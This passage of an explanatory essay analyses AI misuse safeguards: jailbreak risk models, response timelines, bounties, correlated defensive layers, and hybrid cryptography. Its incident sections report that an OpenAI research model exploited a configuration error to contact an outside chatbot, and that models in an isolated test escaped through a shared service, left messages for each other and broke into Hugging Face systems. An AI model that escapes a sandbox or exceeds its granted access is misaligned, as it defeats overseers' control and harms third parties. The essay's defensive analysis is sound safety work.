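4. On that date, find the point on the faster curve with the same chance of success, and continue from there.
5. Repeat the simulation many times and average the harm per unit of time.

Suppose an attacker reaches a 10% chance of success after 200 hours without safeguards and 500 hours with them, and a 20% chance after 400 hours without safeguards and 1,000 hours with them. If the jailbreak appears at hour 500, the attacker needs only another 200 hours to reach 20%, instead of another 500.

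In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk climbs after a jailbreak appears and takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit, which leaves about two months to notice the rise. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and recommend that developers hold response drills before release.

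The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as one without safeguards. This is cautious, because jailbroken models often give poorer answers. It also assumes that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on the current chance of success and the assistant in use. That would be wrong for someone who has finished everything except one difficult step, since a single answer might complete the project. The third assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, although news of it could attract more. (The published pseudo-code also counts progress made before the jailbreak twice, presumably by mistake, which would overstate the risk.)

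### How long can the safeguards stay broken?

A simpler calculation shows how much time the developer has. Let f be the share of the year during which a universal jailbreak works, R_post the expected harm per year with working safeguards, and R_pre the expected harm per year without any. The total is then roughly

R = (1 − f) × R_post + f × R_pre.

Suppose R_post is 1, R_pre is 10 and the acceptable limit is 2. The safeguards can be broken for at most one ninth of the year, or about 41 days. If news of a jailbreak doubles the number of attempts while it works, that maximum falls to 19 days. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Jailbreaks available that often would put R between 1.9 and 2.8, a range that includes the limit.

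The formula overstates the harm from a short failure if an attack takes months, because an attacker who loses the jailbreak after a week has gained only a week's help. But it understates the harm if attackers can save answers for later. A program can send 60 requests in minutes, and the attacker keeps the answers after the jailbreak is patched. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day. This is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the previous experiment, but not if the attacker can write all the questions in advance.

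### When a response comes too late

A response that takes a month cannot prevent harm that takes days. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts to cause harm that last more than two weeks, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a hospital's network could attack the hospital the same evening. For such threats, the developer needs safeguards that work in real time, or evidence that the harm would be acceptable even without safeguards.

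The developer may also fail to notice the jailbreak. The secret software flaws that RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average, far longer than the two months available here. A private jailbreak helps fewer attackers than the simulation assumes, so the harm should grow more slowly. But a seller with a few careful customers could keep one working for a long time.

A developer cannot respond after people have downloaded a model's weights. Once somebody removes the refusals, f stays at 1 for everyone who has that copy. The developer therefore has to show before release that R_pre is acceptable, even with future attack methods. The developer of a hosted model is in the same position if someone steals its weights. A developer who is unsure about R_pre can offer the model as a hosted service first.

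### Noticing an attack

Besides continuing to test after release, a developer can pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biology jailbreaks into a continuing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The new reward is more than the novice's whole budget in Clymer and colleagues' example, so a finder would earn more from OpenAI than by selling to one such novice, though perhaps not more than by selling to several. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the announcement gives no results from the earlier bounty, so outsiders can't tell how well the safeguards held.

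*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws in conventional security, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

A bounty before release can't replace monitoring afterwards. Despite the public bounty for Claude Fable 5, Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards within three days of its release.

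OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company controls its models from training to release. Besides blocking requests as they arrive, OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), AI agents and human reviewers search for users involved in cyberattacks or biological misuse, and can combine evidence from several accounts.

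Even a weak detector can catch an attacker who needs many conversations. If a later review has a 2% chance of flagging each harmful conversation, an attacker who needs 60 of them has a 70% chance of being flagged at least once. But this assumes that the reviews fail independently, and a disguise that works once may work all 60 times.

### From discovery to fix

Some of the most detailed published response times come from a case where a model broke the rules, rather than a customer. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but here more than two hours passed between the start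 of the review and the stop. Drills could shorten that delay.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that output from OpenAI's frontier research models also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, so an attacker can't keep one of these models running by disabling that system. These controls cover research, so we can't infer from the 35 seconds how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a public model.

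A company can withdraw a public model quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1. The repaired Fable 5 had a new classifier that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

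Because Anthropic suspended access, the weakness was open to the public for only about three days. If the model had stayed available until July 1, the weakness would have been open for 22 days, more than half of the 41-day allowance in the example above. Anthropic classed this weakness as minor, so the comparison concerns only the timing. A government ordered the suspension, so it is weak evidence that a developer would withdraw a profitable product by choice. OpenAI did choose to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, but that did not take a service away from customers.

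A developer is more likely to restrict access if it can do so selectively. With reliable identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving the customers whom the order didn't affect. Fable 5 already had one selective control, which sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had deliberately made these safeguards strict, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

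Strict settings also block legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A developer can return to stricter settings for a few days while it prepares a narrower fix. But whenever it loosens the settings, its earlier red-team results are from tests of a system that is no longer in use.

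### Do patches hold?

A patch that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker. The figure for Fable 5 also doesn't show how well the classifier handles altered versions of the technique. To test this, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer make several edited versions, give each to a different tester, and measure how much the testers achieve while the patching system responds.

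The speed of patching matters only in relation to the speed of the attackers. If a patch takes d hours and finding the next jailbreak takes s hours, the system is open for a share of the time equal to

f = d / (d + s).

The UK AI Security Institute needed 7 hours to find a jailbreak for one model. If each new jailbreak took that long to find and was patched 24 hours later, the system would be open to attack 77% of the time. If the search took 50 hours, the share would be 32%. To keep the share to one ninth, the search would have to take at least 192 hours. Search time would fall if several groups searched at once, or if attackers edited an old jailbreak instead of starting again. The developer therefore still needs an estimate of the attackers' speed.

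### Layers that fail together

A second safeguard can limit the harm when one fails, provided that the same attack doesn't defeat both. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the figure is 5%. When each layer misses a share p, the share that gets through both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures.

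| Correlation | Share of attacks that get through both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of successful attacks.

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test in which its models were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models got round both restrictions through one internal service, intended for fetching software components. They used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, and they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two restrictions looked separate but depended on the same service. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

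Few published tests show how much the layers of a deployed assistant overlap. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the model's refusals stopped only 14%, and 4.4% succeeded with classifiers added. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that got past the refusals. To calculate the correlation between the layers' failures, we would also need to know how many of the refused attacks the classifiers would miss. But the refusals stopped so few attacks that the combination can't have been much stronger than the classifiers alone.

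Yang and colleagues found blind spots in all eight AI code reviewers, which is clearer evidence of correlated failures, though for a different task.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they depend on different things. An identity check, for example, doesn't depend on the text, so a disguise that gets a request past the classifiers doesn't help an attacker pass it. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for vetted users. Clymer and colleagues mention protection outside the AI company, such as making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This can reduce the damage even if every safeguard on the assistant fails.

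### Hybrid and replaceable cryptography

Cryptographers can combine two schemes in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. Two computers use each scheme to agree on a secret, then mix the two secrets into a single key. If a company had paired SIKE, which had an estimated 108 bits of security, with an established scheme offering 128 bits, the 2022 attack on SIKE would have left it with 128 bits against ordinary computers.

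The schemes in a hybrid should rest on different mathematics, because one new idea could break two structured-lattice schemes at once. In November 2026, CIRG encouraged such hybrids and recommended systems in which each scheme can be replaced quickly. It also urged standards bodies to approve more varied public-key designs, even if they are less efficient. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in older cryptography and said they were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. This supports combining an older scheme with a lattice-based one.

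Replacing a cryptographic scheme takes far longer than patching a classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A company also has to find every use of the old scheme, which Microsoft failed to do with MD5 before the Flame malware appeared.

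A fast replacement can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Suppose a message sent in December 2026 must stay secret for ten years, and breaking its encryption becomes practical in December 2032. The attacker can then read it four years too early, even if the sender replaced the scheme in 2027. To protect everything sent before a replacement, the practical attack must be further away than

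years until the replacement + years the data must stay secret.

If replacing the scheme takes six months and messages must stay secret for ten years, the total is ten and a half years. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because breaking the old scheme doesn't help a forger once everyone has stopped accepting it. A hybrid can protect encrypted messages even after one of its schemes breaks, but only if the sender was already using the hybrid when the attacker recorded the messages.
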